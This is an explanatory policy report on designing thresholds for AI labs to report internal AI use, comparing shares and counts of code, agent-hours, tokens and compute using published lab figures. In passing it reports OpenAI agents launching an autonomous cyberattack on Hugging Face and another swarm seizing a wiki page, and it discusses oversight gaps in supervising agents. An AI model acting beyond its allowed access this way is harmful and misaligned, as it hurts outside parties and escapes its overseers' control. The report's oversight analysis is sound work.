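# Absolute and proportional thresholds for reporting AI use inside AI labs

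## Internal AI use, the purpose of a reporting threshold, and the figures labs have published

Companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models, or AI labs, also use those models in their own work. This is called internal use, whether or not the public can also use the models. Engineers have the models write and test code, run experiments and monitor training runs, and much of this work goes into building the next model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that run the whole process. Agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, do a growing share of this work.

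A government that wants labs to report when their internal AI use becomes extensive has to define "extensive". It can set the threshold as a share, such as half of all research labour at the lab, or as a count, such as a million hours of agents' work a month. Both address the same concern, but they cover different labs, often at different times, because a share also depends on everything else the lab does.

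### Use before release

Frontier labs (those building the most capable models) first use their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and revision, before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). The paper gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which Anthropic's staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Researchers also often start using new models for their own work before the public gets them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). That report is based on a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with lab staff, officials and academics.

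The gap may widen for commercial reasons. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in an AI lab, so a lab may gain more from internally using a model that can do some of their work than from selling access to it, which would let competitors use it too. For this reason, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect labs to keep a growing number of systems entirely to themselves, possibly for as long as the systems are in service. Since that forecast, the large labs have continued to release new models.

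Stix and colleagues define "internal deployment" as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This is narrower than internal use in the sense above, which also covers a lab's own use of models it has released. A reporting rule built on their definition would leave out the hours that a lab's agents spend on research with a model already on sale, and a lab could stop its use of a model from counting by releasing that model.

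### Why governments want to know

Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern, which the workshop's participants broadly shared. First, as AI takes over more of the research, people inside the lab understand and control less of it, because there are fewer results that humans can read and less time to read them. Second, if research speeds up, everybody else (executives, officials, the public) has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Both concerns reflect the possibility of what the workshop report calls "major strategic surprise", in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders see little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

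Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets, and they argue that automation can widen or narrow this gap. Agents work fast and produce more code than people can review. But they also leave extensive logs, and a lab can monitor them continuously in a way that no human employee would tolerate. A high level of automation is therefore a reason to ask about a lab's oversight, but not in itself evidence of poor control.

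Events in the summer of 2026 made calls for labs to report their internal AI use more urgent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It also reported that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose this incident. OpenAI paused some training in response to the Hugging Face attack.

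Sources disagree about how far the automation has gone. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the lab's latest gains and faster pace of releases to progress in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to improve their own successors. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, relays the remarks from the Financial Times. A month earlier the research group Epoch AI had published a test that points the other way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a new training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and reached 15% of the human technique's improvement. Both findings can be right, since agents may save a lab a great deal of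 time on coding and troubleshooting while contributing few ideas of their own. A regulator cannot determine from a measure of how much a lab uses its agents whether they are mainly saving time or also contributing ideas.

One reason to measure AI use rather than results is that results come late. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, distinguishes AI's contribution to research inputs from any acceleration in research output, and notes that acceleration in output shows up only once a finished model has the new capabilities. A lab can count its agents' hours the same day. This count is early but weak evidence about the pace of progress, and outsiders currently get it only when a lab chooses to publish it. Toner and colleagues describe the public record as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They want better data collected,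 though they doubt it would settle the argument between those who expect AI progress to explode and those who expect it to plateau, since the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Coverage test, usage threshold and report

A rule of this kind has three parts, which are often confused with one another. The coverage test determines which companies the rule applies to. The usage threshold is the level of internal AI use above which a covered company must report. The report is what the company then discloses.

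A hypothetical rule might cover any company that has trained a model with more than a stated amount of computing power and has annual revenue above $100 million. The company would have to notify the government within 30 days of any month in which its agents work more than a million hours. The notice would have to name the models in use, describe the research they do and set out the safeguards. Training compute and revenue make up the coverage test, the million hours is the usage threshold, and the notice is the report. The legislature could change each part separately. For example, it could halve the revenue figure to cover more companies at the same level of use, or require a longer notice without changing the coverage test or the usage threshold.

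A statute may contain many numbers but no usage threshold, because the numbers all concern the size of the company or its models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI do address internal use, and Maheshwari and colleagues summarise them as requiring plans and risk reports for it. They recommend that a lab write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A lab that used the same model ten times as heavily a year later would not trigger another report, because only the introduction of such a model does.

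The usage threshold also serves a different purpose from the report. A lab might count agent-hours only to find out whether it has to file, then submit a report on safeguards that includes no usage figures. Or a government could skip the threshold and require every covered company to submit its usage figures each quarter. The case for a threshold is mostly that it saves staff time. Nearly every software company now uses AI to write some of its code, and an agency with a small staff gains little from being told this. The agency can use a threshold to decide when to look more closely, but only if reaching that level of use indicates something meaningful, which depends first on the unit of measurement.

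### The units

Lines of code are the oldest unit and the one labs quote most. A lab can report the number of lines its models write or their share of all lines. Neither figure reflects the quality or difficulty of the code, or any research work other than code.

An agent-hour is one hour of running time by one agent, regardless of how much the agent gets done. An hour from a fast, capable agent counts the same as an hour from a slow one or one stuck in a loop. An instance is a running copy of a model, and several can run at once. Counting instances shows how many copies are running at a given moment, but not how long each one runs.

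Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Tokens are easy to count because every provider of AI models already meters them for billing. But a token count doesn't show what the text was for, and a wordy model uses more tokens than a concise one for the same result.

Compute is computing power, which a lab can measure in operations, hours of chip time or money. It covers both training, in which a model learns, and inference, in which a trained model runs. Only inference corresponds to agents at work, and a figure for total compute doesn't show how much of it was inference. Money puts everything on one scale, including the salaries of human researchers, but doesn't account for changes in price. If the price per token halves, a lab can double its use without spending more.

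One project shows how the units relate. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers, in about a week, closed 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result, and that the agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That comes to $22.50 per agent-hour. Had the agents found nothing, the same 800 hours and the same $18,000 would have gone into the count. (Anthropic also notes that the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring.)

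Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that several together do better. For confidential reporting to governments, they favour four: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process, the distribution of compute among uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They do not include agent-hours or lines of code, although the figures labs have published are about agent time and code.

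### OpenAI's figures for August 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) compares the working time of agents and people. Before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday here is eight hours, which OpenAI restated when it repeated the figure in a later post. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. Many agents run at the same time, so the ratio does not mean that one agent does three days of a researcher's work in a day.

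If an hour of an agent's time counts the same as an hour of a person's, a ratio of 3.1 means that agents supplied about 76% of the total (3.1/4.1), and a ratio below one means that they supplied less than half. By this measure, OpenAI's research organisation would have crossed a threshold of half of all research labour around June 2026. OpenAI does not make this conversion itself, and treating the two kinds of hour as equal is a strong assumption.

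Calculating total agent hours requires the number of researchers as well as the ratio. Two labs could both have a ratio of 3.1 while one has 1,000 researchers and the other has 100. If each researcher works 21 eight-hour days a month, agents work 520,800 hours a month at the larger lab and 52,080 at the smaller one, even though the agents' share of the work is the same at both.

Several details of the method affect how reliable the 3.1 ratio is. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the ratio counts more people than the word suggests. The measurements cover most agent usage but not all of it. The ratio also assumes an eight-hour day, and if staff worked ten hours, it would drop to about 2.5. It is unclear whether the 3.1 includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do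 part of its task. OpenAI says that it includes them only when discussing its figures on how many agents researchers run at once. eWeek takes the 3.1 to include them too, which is plausible. A rule written in agent-hours would have to specify whether subagents count, since one request from a researcher can start a whole tree of them.

OpenAI also reports usage in dollars. At the start of 2026, the median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on API prices, which are what an outside developer would pay to use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, not what the computing costs OpenAI. If the top tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600, the average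 across all researchers is at least $940 a day, even if the bottom half use nothing. The top tenth account for $700 of that minimum. A threshold on the typical researcher's use would therefore reflect different people's usage than a threshold on the lab's total.

A third measure is the number of researchers who run four or more agents at the same time. OpenAI shows this number rising. It is based on each researcher's daily peak, so someone who runs four agents for ten minutes counts the same as someone who runs four all day.

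OpenAI classified the agents' tokens using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went on research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The 3.1 agent-workdays therefore include a lot of supervised work and very little setting of direction. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary. It also reports that each active experimenter was running more experiments in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025, and that its available compute had grown significantly over the same period.

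The same document reports that on 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Assignments to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall because those models were the larger group. Total use therefore hardly changed. These were training runs rather than agents doing research, but a regulator who tracked only total agent-hours or tokens could miss a similar shift towards or away from the model of most concern.

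### Shares of code

Google's figures go back furthest. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that AI generated about a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by late 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave investors the 50% figure with its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. People still cite it, though it is now well out of date. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both companies, gave the 75% figure in a statement on 22 April. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes him as saying that the code is AI-generated and approved by engineers.

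The denominator is all new code at Google, including code for search, maps and advertising, so the figure is weak evidence of how far Google DeepMind has automated the research behind its models.

No newer percentage has replaced the 75%, which EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used on 21 October. Pichai declined to update the number in an interview that month, which Fraga (2026) covered on 22 October in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. According to Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, he called it "like meaningless", arguing that AI now deeply influences every part of the code Google touches. Google instead follows other measures, including rollbacks, the withdrawal of changes that engineers have already made. Rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model.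 A Chinese report of the interview, by 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, adds that the volume of code rose by 30% over the same weeks. Pichai has a point about the percentage, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to write a share of code into law, since the lab with the best-known figure no longer thinks it worth computing.

Anthropic's figure is more precise about what it covers. As of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The percentage is a share of lines merged to production, meaning the software Anthropic actually runs. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which is higher because it includes scripts and experimental code, according to a footnote. The 80% is described there as conservative, because the system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps and because other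 software generated some of the remaining lines. The higher figure may be more relevant to a question about research, since researchers write experimental code.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If 80% of the typical engineer's lines are attributed to Claude, as in the company as a whole, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times the 2024 daily total. Lines not attributed to Claude may therefore have grown by up to 60% since 2024, even though their share of the total fell sharply. Claude's share rose because it added a great deal of code, and people may not have written any less.

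Outside the labs, the only figures come from surveys. In one reported by EconoTimes, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, ran the survey. "Significantly assisted" is much looser than "generated", and the respondents were guessing about their own work.

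The published figures line up as follows.

| Company and figure | Date | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | mid-August 2026 | research organisation | ratio, convertible to a share |
| OpenAI: over $600 (median) and over $7,000 (90th percentile) a day | mid-August 2026 | inference per researcher, at API prices | count, per person |
| OpenAI: researchers running four or more agents at once | rising in 2026 | daily peaks, with subagents | count of people |
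| Anthropic: more than 80% | May 2026 | lines merged to production | share |
| Anthropic's leaders: 90% or more | public estimate | code including scripts and experiments | share |
| Google: 75% | April 2026 | all new code in the company | share |

Google publishes a count of the tokens its models process through its programming interfaces, but the count does not isolate use by Google's own researchers. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that the rate was about 22 billion tokens a minute, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, put it at nearly 32 billion by late October. Pichai presented the count as a sign of demand from developers and business customers.

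The three labs each publish a different measure. OpenAI's ratio covers time in the research organisation, Anthropic's percentage covers lines of code in production, and Google's covers all new code. Expressing Anthropic's AI use as OpenAI does would require the hours that Anthropic's agents run and its researchers work, while the reverse conversion would require the authorship of each line OpenAI merges. The three percentages that can be derived from the published figures, 76, 80 and 75, are close together by coincidence.

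## Thresholds set as a share of code, labour or compute

A share threshold expresses the level of internal AI use as a fraction. A lab adds up the work that its models did in some period, divides this by all work of the same kind, and must report once the result passes a stated percentage:

share = AI work ÷ total work

Labs' published figures and researchers' proposals for measuring automation yield four versions.

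| Version | AI work | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| Code | lines that AI wrote | all new lines |
| Labour | agent-hours | agent-hours plus human hours |
| Compute | internal inference | all compute |
| Spending | cost of research compute | all research spending |

In the code and labour versions, people did whatever AI did not, so 50% means that people and AI contributed equal amounts of code or labour. The compute version doesn't count human work. The rest of its total is training, experiments and serving customers, which can use most of a lab's chips even if its researchers no longer write any code. The spending version compares the cost of all research compute with salaries and all other costs, so a training run counts towards the AI side even if no agent was involved.

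A company can be far above a given percentage on one measure and far below it on another. By May 2026, AI accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. For the week of 13 to 20 July, the company estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic would therefore have exceeded a 50% threshold based on code, but not one based on compute.

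### Compute and spending

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics of automation. Metric 12 corresponds to the compute version of the threshold, and Metric 13 to the spending version. For Metric 12, a lab would record how many computing operations it uses for each of seven activities: pre-training, mid-training and post-training (successive stages of training), evaluation, experimentation, internal inference, and external deployment (mostly serving customers). If agents are taking over research, compute should shift towards internal inference.

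Internal inference also rises when a company grows, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with external inference. Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute for its own agents and 40 for its customers. If the lab doubles in size and works as before, the figures become 20 and 80, and the ratio stays at one to four. If its researchers instead hand more work to agents, internal inference might rise to 30 while customers still use 40. The comparison distinguishes these two cases well, but it misleads when customer use changes independently. If a popular product raised external inference from 40 to 160 while the lab's agents went from 10 to 20, the ratio would halve even though research use had doubled. Chan and colleagues accept that markets and investors influence the split between internal and external inference, and that efficiency gains can reduce the compute needed for the same activity.

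Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of Metric 12 as moderate to high. Labs already track compute closely to control costs, and pre-training requires them to reserve hardware months ahead, so most of the new work would be sorting jobs into categories. Outsiders can make rough estimates from spending figures, such as those in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated share of under a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Metric 12 would also require separating the agents' inference from training within the research portion. Labs may resist this. Chan and colleagues rate the data as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab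 uses it. Many labs stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure.

Metric 13 is the capital share of AI research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

The capital share is the proportion of a lab's total spending, including labour, compute and other costs, that goes to compute. As AI takes over work from researchers, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues consider this metric highly feasible, since separating the two costs is ordinary accounting, and only moderately sensitive, since it shows how a lab divides its budget without exposing its techniques. However, a rise in the capital share is ambiguous, because it can also occur when a lab starts larger training runs, pays more for chips or wastes compute. Chan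 and colleagues suggest using Metric 12 alongside it to distinguish spending on inference from spending on training.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under capabilities, a lab would state what proportion of its internal inference goes to internally deployed models and what proportion to others. It could measure this in operations, chip-hours or tokens, averaged over the month before publication. The reason is that a model can do much more with more inference, so training compute alone is a poor guide to what an internal model can do. Under usage, the lab would describe the models' tasks, how long they usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to its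 training pipelines a human expert reviews.

Because the denominator is internal inference alone, a new training run or a surge in customers does not change the proportion. But a lab that ran ten times as many agents on the same mix of models would report the same figure, so the proportion is a poor measure of how much a lab uses AI internally. It is also unclear how to classify some models. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can also use it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the fraction as a split between internally deployed and public models, but a public model that does research would count as both.

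The choice of unit can matter just as much. If a large model produces 10% of a lab's internal tokens but uses ten times as much compute per token as the lab's other models, it accounts for about 53% of the operations used for internal inference. Charnock and colleagues do not include a model's share of internal inference among the four disclosures they would prioritise, but they do include the proportion of pipeline changes that a human expert reviews.

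### Saturation

A share of labour cannot exceed 100%, and it rises more slowly as it approaches that limit. If agents work r hours for every human hour, and an agent's hour counts the same as a person's, the agents' share of the total is r/(1 + r). The table shows how this share relates to r.

| Agent-hours per human hour | Agents' share of hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.1 | 76% |
| 5.7 | 85% |
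| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how labs delegate research to agents, reports that OpenAI's ratio of agent work to human work rose from 3.1 in August to 5.7 in November 2026. Agent work per human workday grew by 84%, while the agents' share of the work rose by about nine percentage points. A rise in the share from 90% to 95% would more than double the ratio, from 9 to 19. The change is easier to see in the human share, which would halve from 10% to 5%.

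The important differences may lie in this compressed range. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold increase in its staff's productivity, and has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress this way would take an increase about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. If human hours stay constant and agents' hours are worth as much as people's, five times the labour corresponds to an agents' share of 80%, and forty times to 97.5%. (This treats faster labour and more labour as equivalent, which is not quite right.) A legislature that wanted its threshold to mark a doubling of the pace would have to choose a figure between those two shares, and OpenAI's 85% already falls in that range.

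The share of code written by AI saturates earlier. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude had written more than 90% of its merged code as of November. Once every large lab is above 90%, the figure barely distinguishes one from another. A lab at 92% has 11.5 lines of AI code for each human line and a lab at 96% has 24, yet the four-point gap could come entirely from how they attribute lines. The same attribution error also changes this ratio more as the share rises. If a lab's software fails to credit AI with three of every hundred lines, a recorded share of 50% means a true share of 53%, or 1.13 AI lines per human line instead of 1. A recorded share of 95% means a true share of 98%, or 49 AI lines per human line instead of 19.

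The last few per cent of automation can also matter most. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab might automate nearly all its research and still have to wait for people at one stage, such as choosing research directions. Automating that stage could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that shares of code and ratios of agent to human workdays are already saturated or soon will be. They add that labs now run so many agents that any ratio of AI to human work will be inflated. Their example is OpenAI's machine-verified solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for which the company ran around 10,000 agents over 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours if all of them ran throughout. At a lab where 1,000 researchers work a total of about 168,000 hours a month and agents work the same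 number, one such project would raise the agents' share of that month's hours from 50% to 86%. The lab would also need to know whether a mathematics project counted as AI research.

One way to avoid saturation is to count only work in which AI has a larger role. Researchers have proposed a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Anthropic has applied it to its own research. The company puts more than 90% of the work at or above the level "AI collaborates", where agents do large parts of the work under close human direction. At the next level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the result. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. A threshold on AI-led work would still distinguish between labs that all exceed 90% on the looser measure, but it may also saturate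 soon if that growth continues.

An average can also hide the case a regulator most wants to find. If AI leads every task in one of ten equally sized lines of research, and about 18% of the tasks in each of the other nine, the average is 26%, even though one line already runs without people doing any of the tasks. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want labs to report the level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

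### How the denominator moves the result

Shares of compute and spending can also change when AI use stays the same. Suppose a lab devotes 10 of its 100 units of compute to internal inference, then starts a training run that doubles its total to 200. Its agents do the same work as before, but their share of compute falls from 10% to 5%. A lab could therefore drop below a threshold just as it began training a much more capable model.

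The same training run moves the spending share in the opposite direction. If the lab was spending $450 million on research compute and $50 million on salaries and other costs, doubling its compute spending to $900 million raises its capital share from 90% to about 95%. The lab would seem less automated by one measure and more automated by the other, although its agents caused neither change.

Automation can also raise the capital share to 95%. If the lab kept its original budget of $500 million but replaced $25 million of salaries with inference, it would spend $475 million on compute and $25 million on everything else. A regulator who saw only the percentage could not tell whether a lab had replaced half its non-compute spending or bought more chips for training. The capital share is also high to begin with, because large training runs are expensive whether or not agents help with them.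 This lab was at 90% before either change, and it might have had no agents at all.

Compute budgets are growing fast enough for these effects to matter. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a lab's total compute quadrupled in a year while its agents' use of compute doubled, an agent share of 12% would fall to 6%.

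A rule could avoid some of this by leaving training out of the denominator, so that internal inference is compared only with other inference. Changes in customer demand would then affect the share. Averaging over a year would smooth out the effect of individual training runs starting and ending, but the average would be slower to show real changes in internal use.

### Padding, categories and outside checks

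A lab that wants to stay below a share threshold can use less AI or enlarge the total, and enlarging the total is usually easier. If a lab has 1,000 researchers and its agents work 3.1 hours for every researcher hour, agents supply 76% of the hours. If the lab also counts the hours of 3,000 employees in sales, support and administration, the agents' share drops to 44%. It can also enlarge the total for code by including the software behind its consumer products, and the total for compute by including everything its customers use. If the rule doesn't define the total, a lab can do this without being dishonest. Labs already differ in what they count; OpenAI, for example, counts project managers as researchers.

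It is also unclear which compute to count as internal inference in the numerator. During reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text for a scoring system to grade. This is technically inference, but a lab might reasonably count it as post-training. Models also evaluate other models and generate their training data. Suppose that out of 100 units of compute, coding and research agents use 10, models doing evaluations use 5, and text generation during reinforcement learning uses 25. Internal inference is 10% of the total if the lab counts only the agents, 15% if it adds the evaluations, and 40% if it also adds the text generation.

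The agents' share of labour, measured in hours, also depends on whether waiting time counts. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. If people at a lab work 168,000 hours a month and agents have sessions open for 840,000, the agents' share would be 83% counting all session time, or 50% counting only the active fifth.

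Standard definitions would remove much of this freedom. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring spending with the definitions of research and development that tax authorities already use. OpenAI has sorted its agents' tasks using Epoch AI's classification, and Pistillo and colleagues want a common standard based on that classification. The labs have some interest in agreeing on a standard. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it published its figures partly to help the field agree on shared measurement standards.

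Labs then have to apply the definitions to millions of jobs. Chan and colleagues propose using one classifier to tag the jobs that staff and agents submit to a computing cluster, and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. Each lab would run these classifiers on its own data, and a small bias in borderline cases could keep it under the threshold. A regulator could test for this bias by having each lab's classifier sort the same sample of jobs, with the correct categories agreed beforehand.

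Researchers disagree about how tempted labs would be to misreport. Chan and colleagues think that a lab might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a report without access to the lab's models and infrastructure, but they think labs have little incentive to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can later use against the lab. Their argument is more convincing for general disclosures than for a threshold, because a lab just above the threshold can avoid filing by reporting a slightly lower number.

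Outside checks are the obvious remedy, and some have been tried. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor metrics including the share of research done by AI and the allocation of compute.

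METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a lab may still withhold from the public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. These limits matter less for a threshold, because an evaluator with full access could confirm to a regulator that a lab is above or below the line without publishing the underlying data.

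### The case for shares

A share measures how far a lab depends on AI, which is directly relevant to the concern that people are losing control of the research. At a ratio of 19 agent-hours per human hour, each hour of human attention has to cover 19 hours of agents' work, whether the lab has 50 researchers or 5,000. A lab's total agent-hours don't show how many people are there to supervise the agents. Human attention is already limited. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that its agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, of which staff manually review about 50.

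Labs may also be more willing to disclose a percentage, because it reveals less about their size. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend normalised or high-level summaries where labs don't want to publish how they allocate compute. But they warn that even news of a shift towards internal use could prompt competitors to speed up their own automation. Readers can also convert a percentage into an amount once the total is public. Anthropic, for example, spent more than half of $8.9 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. If the 12% it estimated for a week in July had applied to the whole half-year, AI-driven research would have used more than $530 million of compute.

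The remaining advantage of a share is that it adjusts to growth. If a lab doubles both its staff and its agents, its labour share stays the same, so a legislature doesn't need to revise the threshold when the industry grows. It may still need to do so as agents become more common. Agents already account for well over 50% of combined hours at OpenAI's research organisation, and once that is true of every large lab, a 50% threshold will only identify labs the government already knows about. Raising it to 90% and later to 95% would restore some of its use. The legislature could also write the rule as a ratio, such as 10 or 20 agent-hours per human hour, which would cover the same labs as the equivalent percentage and show more clearly how large each increase is.

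## Thresholds set as a count of agent-hours, tokens or instances

A lab applies a count threshold by adding up its internal AI use over some period and reporting once the total passes a fixed amount. That amount does not depend on how many hours people worked or how much compute went to training.

The legislature has to choose a unit, a period, and whether to measure the total, the average or the peak. Once the period is fixed, a total and an average are equivalent. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a million agent-hours a month is an average of about 1,389 agents running continuously. A peak can give a different result. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 agents all month and adds 10,000 more for one 48-hour project. Its total is 1.2 million agent-hours (720,000 + 480,000) and its peak is 11,000 agents. Another lab that ran 1,700 agents all month would have a slightly higher total, but a reporting threshold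 of more than 5,000 agents at once would cover only the first lab. The first lab could avoid reporting by spreading the project over five days with 4,000 extra agents. A peak threshold therefore makes sense if the legislature is worried about sudden bursts of research, and a total if it is worried about the volume of work.

### What goes into the total

Counting subagents can multiply the number of agent-hours. Suppose an agent works for an hour, starts ten subagents, and waits another hour while they run. A lab that counts only the agents its staff start would record two agent-hours. Including the subagents gives 12, or 11 without the parent agent's hour of waiting. If a threshold ignored subagents, a lab could easily stay under it by having them do most of the work.

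Waiting time is harder to deal with, and Claude sessions at Anthropic are idle around 80% of the time. It seems right to exclude time spent waiting for a person, because the agent is doing nothing. But an agent may also start a six-hour experiment and wait for the result. The research continues during those six hours even though the model writes nothing, so a rule that counted only writing time would miss much of what agents do at a lab that runs many experiments.

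Labs also run agents automatically, to test software and to evaluate new models. If a lab evaluates 20 versions of a model in a month on 500 tasks, with ten two-hour attempts at each task, the tests take 200,000 agent-hours. Counting these hours would give a lab just under the threshold a reason to test less, but excluding them would let it stay under the threshold by labelling ordinary research as evaluation. A regulator could require labs to record evaluation hours separately, count only the rest towards the threshold, and check a sample of jobs from both categories.

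The largest question for a token threshold is whether to count text again each time an agent rereads it. At each step, an agent typically sends the model everything in the task so far, plus any new text. If a task takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the task contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000, or 5.05 million. Providers cache the repeated part, storing the results of processing it so that rereading costs less. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents mostly reread text they have already seen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion. In the 100-step example, a token threshold would be about 50 times stricter if cached tokens counted.

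A rule that counts instances has to define what one instance is, because a single copy of a model loaded onto a group of chips can usually serve many agents at once. If each loaded copy serves 50 agents, a lab with 10,000 agents at work has only 200 copies running.

### The case for counts

The main argument for a count is that the amount of AI labour affects how much research a lab can do and how much of it needs checking. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can work in parallel around the clock, as long as there is compute. Suppose agents produce one result that needs review for every five hours of work, and each review takes ten minutes. A lab that uses a million agent-hours a month then needs about 33,000 hours of review, which is full-time work for roughly 200 people. A lab that uses 50,000 agent-hours a month needs about ten people, even if agents supply the same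 share of its labour.

The amount of labour is a weaker guide to the pace of progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and notes that compute also limits progress. A lab that doubles its number of agents but has no spare chips for experiments may not progress much faster.

A count is also harder to manipulate than a share, which a lab can lower by adding its sales staff to the total or starting a training run. To lower a count, the lab has to use less AI or argue that some of its use shouldn't count, so most disputes would be about the definitions.

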